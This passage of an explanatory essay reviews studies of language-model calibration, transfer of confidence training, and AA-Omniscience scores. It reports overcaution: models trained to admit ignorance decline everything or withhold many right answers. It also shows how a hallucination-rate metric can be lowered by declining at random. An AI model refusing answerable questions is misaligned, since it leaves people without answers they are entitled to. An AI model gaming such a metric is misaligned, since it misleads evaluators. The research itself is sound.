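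The limit may be less strict than this. Ferrando and colleagues found an internal feature in a small model that helped predict errors about familiar names, though it might also have been responding to wavering between answers. Reasoning can also sometimes correct a consistent error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and reliably found the one D. R1 could check its answer by spelling, but a model may have no way to check an obscure fact or an answer in a field whose methods it hasn't learned.

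The experiment used only small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and measured distance from the training data in only one way. Larger reasoning models might learn a more useful signal, but researchers would have to test whether that signal still worked on questions far from the training data.

### Transfer to other subjects

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) also tested whether confidence training carries over to new subjects. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured the model's consistency, meaning how often it gave its most common answer. They then calculated how often answers with that level of consistency were right, and trained the model to state that percentage.

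The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on three sets of questions together:

| Test questions | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (trained) | 52% | 67% | 61 points | 4 points |
| School mathematics (trained) | 53% | 77% | 75 points | 6 points |
| Trivia (trained) | 75% | 86% | 42 points | 8 points |
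| Common misconceptions (new) | 67% | 73% | 10 points | 18 points |
| Medicine (new) | 71% | 75% | 23 points | 18 points |
| Law (new) | 58% | 63% | 33 points | 20 points |

Discrimination improved on all three new sets, though less than on the trained ones. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on common misconceptions. That decline fits the findings of Yax and colleagues, since we would most expect a model to make the same mistake every time on misconceptions. But this is only one set, and the model was already fairly well calibrated on it.

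A further experiment helps explain why calibration carried over so poorly. Steyvers and colleagues trained another version of the model to report its consistency without first converting it into a chance of being right. This version distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well, but its calibration error on academic questions was 31 points, compared with 4 or 5 with the conversion. Good calibration therefore depended on the conversion, which was based entirely on the training subjects. As with the tax lawyer's feeling of confidence, the same level of consistency may mean a lower chance of being right in a new subject.

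Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training a model to rate single answers did not reliably improve these comparisons, nor did training on comparisons reliably improve its ratings. Training intelligence analysts produced similarly narrow gains. Training GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks gave broader gains, but Llama 3.1 70B was worse at comparing new questions after training on both tasks than after training on comparisons alone.

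In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found wider transfer with a different method. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its internal settings. Each copy answered trivia questions and was separately asked whether it knew the answers. It earned 2 points for saying "yes" when its answer was right, 0 for saying "yes" when its answer was wrong, and 1 for saying "no" either way. The researchers then shifted the model towards the copies that scored best and repeated the process.

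The discrimination score measures how much more often a model said "yes" to questions it got right than to those it got wrong. A score of 0 means no difference, and a model that said "yes" to 69% of the first group and 31% of the second would score about 1. Training raised the smallest Qwen model from 0.20 to 0.93. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, although both knew far more of the answers.

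The training used only English trivia, but the model also improved on three other sets of general-knowledge questions, scoring between 0.66 and 1.12. It improved less in other languages, with its score rising from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish and from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese.

Park and colleagues also tested the method on facts that could not have been in the model's original training data. They taught the model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, then trained it as usual on real trivia. Its score on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so it could partly distinguish the facts it had learned from those it had not.

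However, the share of the model's "yes" and "no" replies that were correct fell from 54% to 49%. The model had become better at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its cutoff between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. In the other two experiments, discrimination also carried over to new questions better than calibration did.

These results don't contradict those of Yax and colleagues. A model that has learned an invented fact will probably give the same answer each time, while one that hasn't may vary its guesses, so a signal based on consistency could do well on this test. Some of the improvement might come from detecting which questions are hard for models in general, as Moran and Whiting would object. A stricter test would use questions from a new subject that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, and check whether it still says "yes".

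### The cost of declining too often

Training a model to admit ignorance can go too far. In one experiment, Park and colleagues rewarded a model only for correctly judging whether it would be right, not for being right. It learned to answer every question with "I don't know", which made its performance easy to predict. They also tried an earlier method of teaching models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge. The model scored much better on that method's own measure, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 21%, and its claims to know an answer became a misleading guide to whether it did.

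To find out what is lost when a model refuses, researchers need to know what it would have answered. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for their best guess after every refusal. They gave GPT-5 mini questions about obscure facts under several sets of instructions. One set allowed it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Another asked for its confidence, gave it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and listed scores of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining.

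The following figures, per 100 questions, come from their published rates:

| Instructions | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Declined | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 45 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| May say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 | 26 |
| Confidence, principles and payoffs | 36 | 20 | 44 | 9 |

When GPT-5 mini was allowed to say "I don't know", it avoided most of its wrong answers but also lost more than half of its right ones. Llama 3 8B, with the same permission, answered only 0.2% of the questions. The third set of instructions let GPT-5 mini keep more of its right answers. The payoffs in those instructions made answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence, but only 64% of the model's answers were right, so it still answered too readily.

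The best instructions depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the second and third sets score about equally, at 16 points. If it loses 3 points, simple permission does much better, with about 3 points against −24. If there is no penalty, the model should answer everything. None of these calculations subtract points for withholding a right answer, though withheld answers matter most to people with nobody else to ask.

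### Where public models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and business. A model's main score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, equivalent to the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%. At the launch in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

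Scores have since risen a great deal. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the rise in scores.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

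A model can lower this rate by declining more questions, whether or not they are the ones it would get wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. In the second row of the table, it declines 20 of the 30 questions it would have got wrong. In the third, it declines half of the 90 at random.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
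| Original model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30 |
| Declines 20 wrong answers | 60 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 50 |
| Declines half at random | 30 | 15 | 55 | 21% | 15 |

The model that declines at random has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, even though its refusals are unrelated to which answers would be wrong. It also has the worst main score. Real models can show a similar pattern. On the test's original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters. Far larger models led on accuracy and on the main score.

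In the current version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, 68%. Its main score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong and that it declines or only partly answers the remaining 10%, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers the rest.

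Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 3, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

Developers now have more reason to care about such differences. Raschka reports that Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability gives 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues recommend.

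A good score on AA-Omniscience doesn't show that a model would recognise its limits in a new subject. Models do about equally well on the test's private and public questions, so they haven't simply memorised the public answers. But a developer could train a model on thousands of similar questions and teach it which kinds it tends to get wrong. Yax and colleagues found that this sort of learning did not carry over to distant subjects. The published scores also don't include a best guess after each refusal, so we can't tell how often Gemini 4 Carbon would have been right on the questions it declined.
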